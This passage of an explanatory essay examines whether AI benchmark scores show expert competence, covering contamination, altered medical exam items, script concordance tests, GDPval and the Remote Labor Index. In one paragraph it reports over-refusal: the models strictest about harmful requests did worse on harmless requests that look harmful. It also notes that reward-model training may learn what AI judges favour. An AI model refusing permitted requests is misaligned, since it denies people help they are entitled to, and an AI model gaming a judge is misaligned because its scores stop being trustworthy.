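Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the problems, and α is how sharply the problems separate stronger models from weaker ones. The guessing rate, c, is 0.5 for questions with two options, because a model with no ability would still get half of them right by guessing.

With this model, three large factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covered simple counting and reading of formulas, the second reasoning and common sense, and the third problems with many steps, which was found mostly in the largest AI models. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

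That conclusion seems too strong. A version of the analysis with the S-shaped curve but without the size term produced almost the same three factors, so the factors seem to come mostly from the curve. The new model predicted scores on unseen problem sets better than an existing method 12 out of 19 times, which could be due to chance. Also, if larger models really are better at most things, removing the effect of size removes some real ability, unlike removing the effect of awkward wording.

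The study shows that a general factor needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it. If the factor reflects model size, a high score predicts success on untested work only to the extent that larger models are also better at that work.

### Rewards that a program can check

Training can widen the gap between tested and untested work. In a late stage of training called reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce many answers, then adjust it to make the answers that earn high rewards more likely. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a key and award one point or none. For open-ended requests, developers commonly score the whole response with a reward model, a second AI system trained on human preferences.

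Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Where and What to Reward*, using the same small language model and 5,000 training prompts each time. The table gives average scores on each kind of benchmark.

| Training | Maths and science | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Maths problems with a checked answer | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 46 | 69 | 70 |

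Training on checked maths answers transferred surprisingly well. It improved programming by about 21 points, although the training problems contained almost no programming, and it tripled the conversation score. But its gain in conversation was only about three fifths of the other method's. More checkable questions would probably not have closed that gap, since a comparable model trained on 46 times as many, from a wide range of subjects, did about as badly at conversation.

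These were small models, and good conversation is not the same as professional judgement. Another AI system also marked the conversations, so some of the reward model's advantage may come from learning what AI judges rate highly.

Even so, there is reason to expect a similar effect in professional fields. Tasks that are quick and easy to check are also easy to put in a benchmark and to use as training material. Such training will tend to raise the 95% in the opening example faster than the 50%, even if everyone involved is honest and no test question leaks. The gap need not be permanent, since Yin and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of maths and open-ended requests kept the gains in maths and most of the gains in conversation. Developers with a reliable way to score open-ended professional work could raise both figures.

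### Leaked questions

Contamination raises a model's score without raising its ability. A model that can answer 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test would score 76%, because it gets all of the memorised questions right and 70% of the others. The risk is greater when benchmarks reuse questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams, as Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks did. Models have scored significantly lower on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which suggests that contamination had raised their original scores.

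A benchmark can lose some of its value even if none of its questions leak into the training data. Over several years, developers try many training methods and keep the ones that improve scores on popular tests. Some of those methods will raise scores more than they improve the ability the test is meant to measure.

Contamination seems to matter less for ranking models. Zhu reports that removing benchmarks with signs of contamination from a price index based on benchmark scores barely changed its ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.998). Rankings also changed little on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets. But a score inflated by a few points can still make a claim of expert-level performance wrong.

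### Chains of judgements

A fair score on separate questions can still mislead about work in which the steps depend on one another. If a case requires ten correct judgements and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of success is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With 20 judgements it is about 36%.

The same arithmetic magnifies small differences between systems. A system that gets each judgement right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting all ten right, so a four-point difference on separate questions becomes a 30-point difference on the whole case. Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that this is one reason long software tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than short tasks do.

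The 60% is too low if the system can catch and repair its mistakes. If it repairs half of them in time, each judgement is in effect 97.5% reliable and the chance of success rises to 78%. If it repairs four fifths, the chance rises to 90%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few unusual cases, more cases contain no mistakes. At the extreme, a system that got every judgement wrong in one case out of 20, and made no mistakes in the rest, would complete 95% of its cases.

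So a system that scores 95% on separate questions could score anywhere from 60% to 95% on whole cases, or higher if it corrects its errors well. Much depends on whether it detects that something is wrong, as the firefighter did in the burning house.

### Percentages without a scale

Lewis argues that a score cannot be read as a proportion of mastery, so 95% on a test would not mean 95% of the way to mastery. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A test can put people in the right order even if it is only loosely related to the skill. It can show how much better one person is only if equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in the skill, as equal steps on a thermometer do to equal steps in temperature.

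The value of a gain in score also depends on the work. An autopilot that makes the right control inputs 95% of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a major scientific discovery in 5% of its attempts would be extraordinary. Without a scale for what scores are worth, readers can therefore underestimate a system as well as overestimate it.

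A score above zero may not reflect any knowledge, because guesses can be right. Someone who scores 60% on yes-or-no questions may know the answers to only 20% of them and guess the rest, getting about half of those right.

Combining many benchmarks does not solve the problem. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index places models on a single scale, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as Kearns. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis objects that these distances come from the choice of curve. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the data about as well but spaces the models differently.

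Lewis admits that changing the curve would not alter the broad picture of progress. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks around the abilities of current models. For example, when developers began releasing models that reason at length, benchmark builders made many new reasoning tests. An apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 might partly reflect that change in the tests, though he calls his evidence for this far from conclusive. He thinks time horizons have a similar problem.

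If Lewis is right, it makes sense to say that a system outscored certain experts on certain tasks, but little sense to say that it has 95% of an expert's competence. The 68% in the opening example needs the same caution because it gives every task equal weight, so a routine letter counts as much as a life-or-death decision. Lewis recommends arguing about specific consequences where possible. For example, to judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, one could look at the number of incidents and the price of insurance as well as test scores.

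### When scores are too low

Scores can also understate what a system can do, often because of how the evaluators ran the test. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that had reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. The replicators did not find the improvements, because the papers' scores for the original models were much too low. Such errors can come from the wording of the instructions, a limit on length, or a program that fails to find the right answer in the model's output. Strict formats can also lower scores, because following them can be difficult in itself. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues required one.

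A model looks better in a comparison when the score it is compared with is too low. Stoltz and colleagues cite a study of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the standard methods had done better than the papers reported. An expert baseline that is too low likewise makes a model look more competent relative to experts than it is.

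Refusals also lower scores. A model that declines to answer a question about poisons gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer, so a cautious model could appear ignorant on a toxicology exam. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the models that were strictest about harmful requests also tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that gets every question right will score about 95%, and a system that scores 100% has probably seen the key. Studying the answers marked wrong is one of the best ways to check whether a score is too high or too low. It can show whether the model lacked the ability or failed for another reason, and Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders do it.

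A test can understate a model's ability if it limits the model's effort or allows only one attempt. The leaderboard that Zhu used lists the same underlying model several times, at different settings for how much effort it puts into an answer, and a test at a low setting may miss much of what the model can do. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment with repeated trials in which the best results came from answers that the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

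Those rare successes are more useful when a program can check the result. A user can then run the model a hundred times and keep the answer that passes, so a score based on one attempt understates how useful the model is. With a diagnosis or a legal strategy, somebody still has to recognise the best of the hundred answers.

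## Exam questions, and what happens when they are changed

Professional exams are the most familiar evidence that AI systems have expert competence. Licensing bodies use them to decide who may practise law or medicine. Researchers have tested whether passing shows the same competence in a model as in a graduate by comparing exam scores with other measures of performance, and by altering the questions to see whether the scores drop.

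### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates normally have to pass before they can practise. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. According to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, GPT-4 took the essays (30% of the mark) and the performance test (20%) as well as the multiple-choice questions.

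GPT-4 scored 297 on the bar exam, which Tech Brew (2024) reports was enough to pass in every jurisdiction. The dispute was about its percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that 297 is close to the 90th percentile only among people who sat the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had already failed in July, and as a group they score well below other candidates. Among July candidates, 297 was at about the 69th percentile. Among first-time takers it was at the 62nd, and the essays alone were at the 42nd, according to The Tech Tribune's *MIT: GPT-4 Did Not Score 90th Percentile on Bar Exam*.

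Martínez thought the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who had passed if the percentile was supposed to show how GPT-4 compared with an actual lawyer (Live Science, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion. But neither side disputed GPT-4's score of 297. Its percentile changed by almost 30 points for the same answers because the expert baseline changed.

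The argument over which candidates to compare models with is now mostly of historical interest. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination. With scores that high, the more important question is what the exam measures.

### Exams designed for people

Soon after GPT-4's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that professional exams are weaker evidence about machines than about people. Exams mainly test subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and give little weight to practical skills that are hard to test in an exam hall. This matters less for human candidates, who usually learn the two together.

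Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter go further in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026). They argue that for an AI system, an exam measures only performance on the exam itself. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Kim and Yoon (2025), who collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on medical question benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.59, and it would have been near zero if the benchmarks measured only performance on the benchmarks themselves. However, the benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another than with clinical performance.

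The correlation between exams and practice can also look weaker when researchers examine individual cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work by Ahmed Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's correct answers to exam questions only weakly predicted correct answers on real clinical cases. The ranking of models could reverse when the cases came from health records.

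### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached full marks on existing exams, researchers wrote harder ones. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

The builders tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model got it right, so the first scores were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. By late January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the top score, 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney article. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so that figure is probably well out of date.

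The selection method makes both the low start and the later rise hard to interpret. Suppose two models can each answer 30% of a large pool of questions, and the questions one can answer are unrelated to those the other can. If the builders throw out everything the first model gets right, it will score zero on the rest while the second still scores 30%, so the second will look far better although the two are equally able. Some of the early improvement on Humanity's Last Exam could have happened this way, because the builders chose questions that particular models got wrong.

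The exam's creators say a high score would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" but would not by itself suggest that a system could do research on its own. The exam is very broad and difficult, but none of its questions requires following a case from start to finish.

### Removing the right answer

An altered-item experiment can provide some evidence of how a model reaches its answers, which harder questions do not. Researchers take questions that a model answers well and change a feature that should not matter to someone who understands the subject. The same model answers both versions, and because the subject matter stays the same, a difference in score cannot be due to one set covering harder topics. If the score falls, the model may have been relying on the feature that changed.

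*None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposes a general method for multiple-choice tests, replacing the right answer with an option such as "none of the others". A model that has memorised the original answer can no longer find it in the list.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer to each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

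All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell least, from 93% to 84%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues reasoned that a model which worked through the medicine would have scored the same on both versions, since the medicine had not changed. But the altered questions are harder in one respect, because a candidate has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, whereas the original only required choosing the best one. In the article's own example, the right answer was "Reassurance". A doctor who could not find it might pick the mildest treatment listed, assuming that the examiners had included a usable answer. No doctors took the altered test,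 so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped.

The differences between models are harder to explain by the oddness of the questions, because all six models faced the same ones. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers had trained to reason at length, lost much less than the other four. With only 68 questions, the exact size of each loss is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's runs from 3 to 19 points), but the difference between DeepSeek-R1's loss and Llama's is large.

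Newer models seem to do better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026) reported a similar experiment with 100 MedQA questions, in which the prompt invited models to abstain. GPT-5.5 still chose a wrong option 12% of the time when the right one was missing, and 17% of the time when the researchers had removed the context instead. The invitation to abstain probably made this test easier than the one Bedi and colleagues used, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Shuffling the options had no detectable effect on three of the four models, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% with shuffled options and 94% without.

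*CLEAR* (2026), a study of 17 models, calls this kind of weakness a "humility deficit". It is the difference between a model's accuracy when the correct answer is listed and how often the model picks "None of the Above" when it is not. An ordinary exam measures only the first.

### Removing the options or the picture

A more drastic change is to remove the answer options and have the model write its own answer. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) did this with 2,576 medical exam questions.

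| Model | With options | Without options | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.0% | 56.8% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If GPT-5.6 Luna could answer 65.9% of the questions correctly and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would score about 74%, well short of 89.8%. The options must help in other ways, such as by letting a model rule out bad answers or recognise a good one it would not have produced itself. Doctors don't get a list of four possible diagnoses with each patient, so the lower score is probably a better measure of how useful the model would be to them.

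But some of the loss may come from the questions themselves. A question that begins "which of the following" can have several good answers once the list is gone, so a sensible answer may not match the key. Doctors would lose marks for the same reason. The six models also ranked in the same order with and without the options, as they might if removing the options made the test harder for all of them and didn't expose a shortcut that only some had used.

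Researchers can also remove information that a question should require and see whether the score stays high. *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* quizzes pair a short case description with a scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.9% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions with the image and 67.6% without it. On the *JAMA* questions, models' scores stayed fairly stable without the images, so many of those questions may be answerable from the text alone. A high score on them is therefore poor evidence that a model can read scans. A model can score well without the images and without cheating, because a good description often narrows the diagnosis by itself.

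Instead of altering old questions, some researchers write new ones for which the habitual answer is wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses the Einstellung effect, in which experience with a familiar solution stops someone from seeing that it does not fit the present case. Physicians also took this test, and models including o1 did poorly compared with them. This comparison is stronger evidence of a difference between models and people than a drop in the models' scores alone. However, the researchers aimed the questions at the models' expected weaknesses, so the scores do not show how often such cases come up in a clinic.

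### Rules for an invented language

When an exam question is altered, it is hard to know how much a model has learned from similar questions in its training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by inventing languages. They described each language's rules in ordinary English, without giving examples of correct output. They chose rules that would make the right answer look very unlike normal text, so that a model relying on familiar word patterns would tend to get it wrong.

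They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking, collecting 50 outputs from each for every task. The tasks came in three groups:

- **Stories.** Models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, or a story in a language made from those pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs respectively. If the model had simply been echoing its prompt, the last two figures would have been similar.
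- **Double verbs.** Models had to add an extra verb with a special ending, and one version stressed that it should be unrelated in meaning to the first. All the models produced double verbs, and the two verbs were less alike in meaning in that version.
- **Translation.** Models translated sentences using unfamiliar rules for vocabulary and word order. In the harder version, the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models matched the answer key exactly, even on the harder version.

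Llama, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, performed worst. There was no statistically significant difference between its use of the rare letter pairs when told to write in the new language and when only shown the list.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models were following the meaning of the instructions. They take this as evidence against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, the view that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. This result and the one from the altered medical questions can both be right, because a model may be able to follow an unfamiliar rule when the instructions spell it out and still fall back on familiar patterns when a question looks like thousands of others.

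They argue that a plausible answer does not show how it was produced, so a model can succeed on a benchmark that lacks construct validity. This applies to both kinds of experiment. Their own tests counted movement in the predicted direction as success, even if the output was imperfect, and none of the models was close to the best available in 2026. The study shows that some models can work from an unfamiliar rule, but not how reliably they do so or whether they could do it in law or medicine.

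### Scoring against a panel of doctors

The script concordance test, a tool from medical education, is designed for cases on which experienced doctors may disagree. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build one. Each item describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a new fact. The candidate rates whether the fact makes the diagnosis more or less likely, or the treatment more or less appropriate, on a scale from −2 (much less) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more). A panel of experts answers the same items.

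Under the usual scoring rule, an answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. The most popular answer therefore earns full credit, and an answer no panel member chose earns none.

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The new fact is that the patient took a ten-hour flight two days ago. Ten panel members might answer as follows:

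| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 (less likely) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (no change) | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| +1 (somewhat more likely) | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| +2 (much more likely) | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |

The average credit across these ten experts is 0.77, because four of them did not give the most popular answer. So a score of 70% on this test is much closer to expert level than 70% on an ordinary exam.

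There is some evidence that the test measures a skill that grows with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave a version of it to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and qualified specialists 76.7.

A candidate who knows better than the panel will still lose marks. The rule also does not adjust for differences in how people use the scale. Someone who answered +2 in the example agreed with most of the panel that a clot was more likely, but would get only half the credit because the answer was too strong.

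### How models did on the test

In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 script concordance questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). They tested four models in the first version of the study and ten in the published version.

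PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the later results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o (63.9%), o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). Models matched or beat the students on several datasets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The models tended to over-adjust, choosing −2 and +2 too often and 0 too seldom. About 30% of the questions added a fact that should not have changed anything, and the models treated such facts as significant roughly 90% of the time, McCoy told The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*). Experienced doctors generally ignored them. Ordinary exams rarely test this skill of weighing relevance.

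McCoy and colleagues suspect that training models to reason step by step makes them less flexible. The scores are mixed evidence for this. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored higher than o1-preview, which did, but o3 also had this training and scored highest.

Over-adjusting would lower a model's score even when it was right about the direction of a change. Such a model might only need to learn to make smaller adjustments. The errors on irrelevant facts look more serious, because the model changes its answer when the panel does not.

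The same model can also look much more capable in another format. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only 58.2% on the script concordance test. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Peter Brodeur and others compared it with several hundred physicians in five experiments on clinical reasoning. The model matched or exceeded the physicians at text-based triage (deciding how urgent a case is) and at reasoning under uncertainty.

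Other work from 2026 is closer to McCoy's findings. Researchers led by Mass General Brigham gave 21 models cases in which information arrived in stages. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models were better at diagnosis with comprehensive information than at listing possible diagnoses with little. Jiang and colleagues say the models tended to settle on a single diagnosis too early.

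*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a repetition with newer models, and its updated version includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses 194 cases written from real emergency-room notes. As each new piece of evidence arrived, the models rated how it changed the likelihood of a diagnosis and then ranked the competing diagnoses. The reference standard was the agreed view of emergency physicians. Two of them first rated the evidence separately, and they gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

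The physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. GPT-5.2's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking, the highest of the eight models. The "Thinking" version of GPT-5.2 also scored 0.63, so extra reasoning made little difference. Some models seem to over-adjust much more often than others. Claude 4.5 Thinking gave a rating other than "no change" 737 times, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 323 times. These models are about a year old, and their successors may have closed some or all of the gap with the physicians.

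Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models a physician's written reasons at each step. GPT-5.2 Thinking then ranked the right diagnosis first in 86% of cases, up from 70%. The researchers suggest that the models had enough medical knowledge but had trouble using the evidence as it came in. They acknowledge that the written reasons may have drawn attention to the right diagnosis. One of their examples ends by calling a pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis, which gives away part of the ranking.

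## Whole pieces of professional work graded by experts

Most professionals earn their living by producing finished work such as reports, spreadsheets, drawings and programs, rather than by answering exam questions. Since 2025 several groups have tested AI systems on whole pieces of such work. They collect assignments from practitioners, give an AI system the same instructions and files, and have specialists grade the result, often beside a practitioner's version and without knowing who made which. The graders need no answer key and can respond to anything they notice, including faults that nobody thought to list beforehand, so these tests draw on the graders' own judgement.

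In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat a professional on 74% of the assignments in one test of paid work, but on about 4% in another.

### GDPval

The 74% comes from *GDPval*, a benchmark made by OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP and picked 44 occupations within them that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 assignments modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to turn a price list into a quote for a customer. The average assignment takes a professional about seven hours.

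For the published results, graders from the same occupation compared products on 220 of the assignments. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its product as good as or better than the human one 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

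*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the top score to 74% by February, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Comparable figures for newer models are harder to find. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models against one another rather than against people. It rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra also took about half as many steps per task (24 against 45), so its lower rating may simply reflect less work on each task.

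Graders responded to presentation as well as content. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to convert its files to images and check them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. Grading presentation is partly fair, because a report full of black squares is not fit to send to a customer. But Claude Opus 4.1, which won overall, stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who cared most about the numbers might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

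A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed assignments that GPT-5 had lost. They judged about 29% of the losing products unfit for use, including roughly 3% that could have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's product. The rest were usable but weaker than the human's.

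Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long an assignment would take an expert who tries the model first and redoes the work if the result isn't good enough. On average, the experts took 404 minutes to do an assignment and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. With GPT-5, which had a 39% win rate in this analysis, the expected time is 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model to run. That saves roughly a tenth of the time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, trying the model first would have made the expert slower. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how quickly a person can tell good work from bad.

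The assignments also give more detail than a busy manager usually would. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, omitting details like where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. GDPval also excludes assignments that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, so those that remain mostly involve carrying out work after somebody else has decided what needs doing.

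The graded set contains only five assignments per occupation, which limits what it can show about a whole field. An average over 44 occupations can be quite precise and still be a poor guide to how a model would do as, say, a pharmacist.

### The Remote Labor Index

The 4% comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which measures how often a client would accept an AI system's work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) drew mostly on finished work that freelancers had done for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. They ended up with 240 projects, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's product. One brief is for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, based on photographs. On average, the projects cost $633 and took people 29 hours, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

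Three evaluators compare each AI product with the professional's, and the majority decides. Each evaluator judges, as a "reasonable client" would, whether the AI product satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and is good enough to accept. The automation rate is the share of AI products that pass.

At first, almost nothing passed. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Typical failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A novice would have spotted most of these failures. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

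By July 2026 the top rate had risen to 15.8%, reached by Claude Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The rise reflects more generous test conditions as well as better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Their spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the top rate may well be higher.

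The newer set-up also included a second AI system that played a demanding client, criticising each draft until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. This partly answers a common objection to both tests, that models get a single brief and nobody to ask. A real freelancer can show the client a sketch and get feedback. But the AI critic had no information beyond the brief, so 15.8% may still understate what Fable 5 could do with a client who answered questions. On the other hand, the designers excluded projects that depend on talking to the client, such as tutoring, and nobody knows how the models would have done on those.

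### Why the figures are so far apart

Both tests compare AI output with human output on paid work and count a tie as a success, but they differ in several ways.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
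| Graders | Specialists who don't know which product is human | Trained evaluators who use the human product as a reference |
| Standard | At least as good as the human product | The same, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Task length does not seem to be the main obstacle for models, even though on GDPval they won most often on assignments of under two hours and less often as the work got longer. If it were, they should have done much better on short RLI projects than on long ones, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. Models finished some long coding projects in minutes but still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

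Missing information can't explain much of the gap either, because both tests supply everything needed for the task. GDPval's instructions may be more precise, and GPT-5's trouble with shortened instructions in the side experiment suggests that precision helps. But the difference in that experiment was far smaller than 70 points.

A stricter standard for acceptance does not seem to explain the gap between GPT-5's results on GDPval and the RLI, because applying the client's standard to both tests would probably widen it. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons, and the second group of experts found 29% of the losing products unfit for use. So at most about 18% of its work was unusable, and a client might have accepted at least 82%. On the RLI, the acceptable share was 1.7%.

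The remaining difference between the RLI and GDPval is the kind of work they test. The RLI includes only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer. This favoured video, design and 3D modelling, and excluded back-end programming, which models are good at. The software also held the models back. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the test's Linux machines, so the models had to use substitutes, and some relied on a separate video generator that garbled text. GDPval's tasks mostly require documents and Office files, which suit language models much better.

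Neither percentage is therefore a general success rate for professional work. The floor plans are better evidence of whether AI can do an architect's job, and the spreadsheets are better evidence of whether it can do an accountant's.

Both tests also remove the assignment from the organisation that needed it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. OpenAI, announcing one of those two in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promises professional outputs that "match industry standards". Results from one small organisation can't refute that, but its tasks involve colleagues, habits and unfinished work that a self-contained brief leaves out.

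### Grading with a checklist

Having specialists compare whole products is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to grade with a rubric, a checklist that experts write for each assignment. A person or an AI judge marks which items the product satisfies, and the score is usually the share of available points it earns.

HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. It involved 262 physicians from 60 countries, and physicians wrote the rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Rubrics expose such weaknesses well because graders record separately whether a model asked the right question, gave the right warning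 and got the facts right. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, also uses rubrics to grade expert-level tasks.

Rubrics are weaker at measuring proportion, emphasis and what an expert wisely left out. If a client asks a lawyer whether to sign a contract and the rubric lists twelve risks, a letter that mentions all twelve in the same tone scores 12 out of 12. An experienced lawyer might say that ten of the risks rarely matter, without naming them, and spend the letter on the two that could ruin the client. That letter is more useful, but it scores 2 out of 12. A careful rubric author will give the two serious risks more weight or deduct points for padding. But the author still has to foresee each way an answer could go wrong, and a ratio of points cannot easily show that an answer covers everything but fails to convey what matters most.

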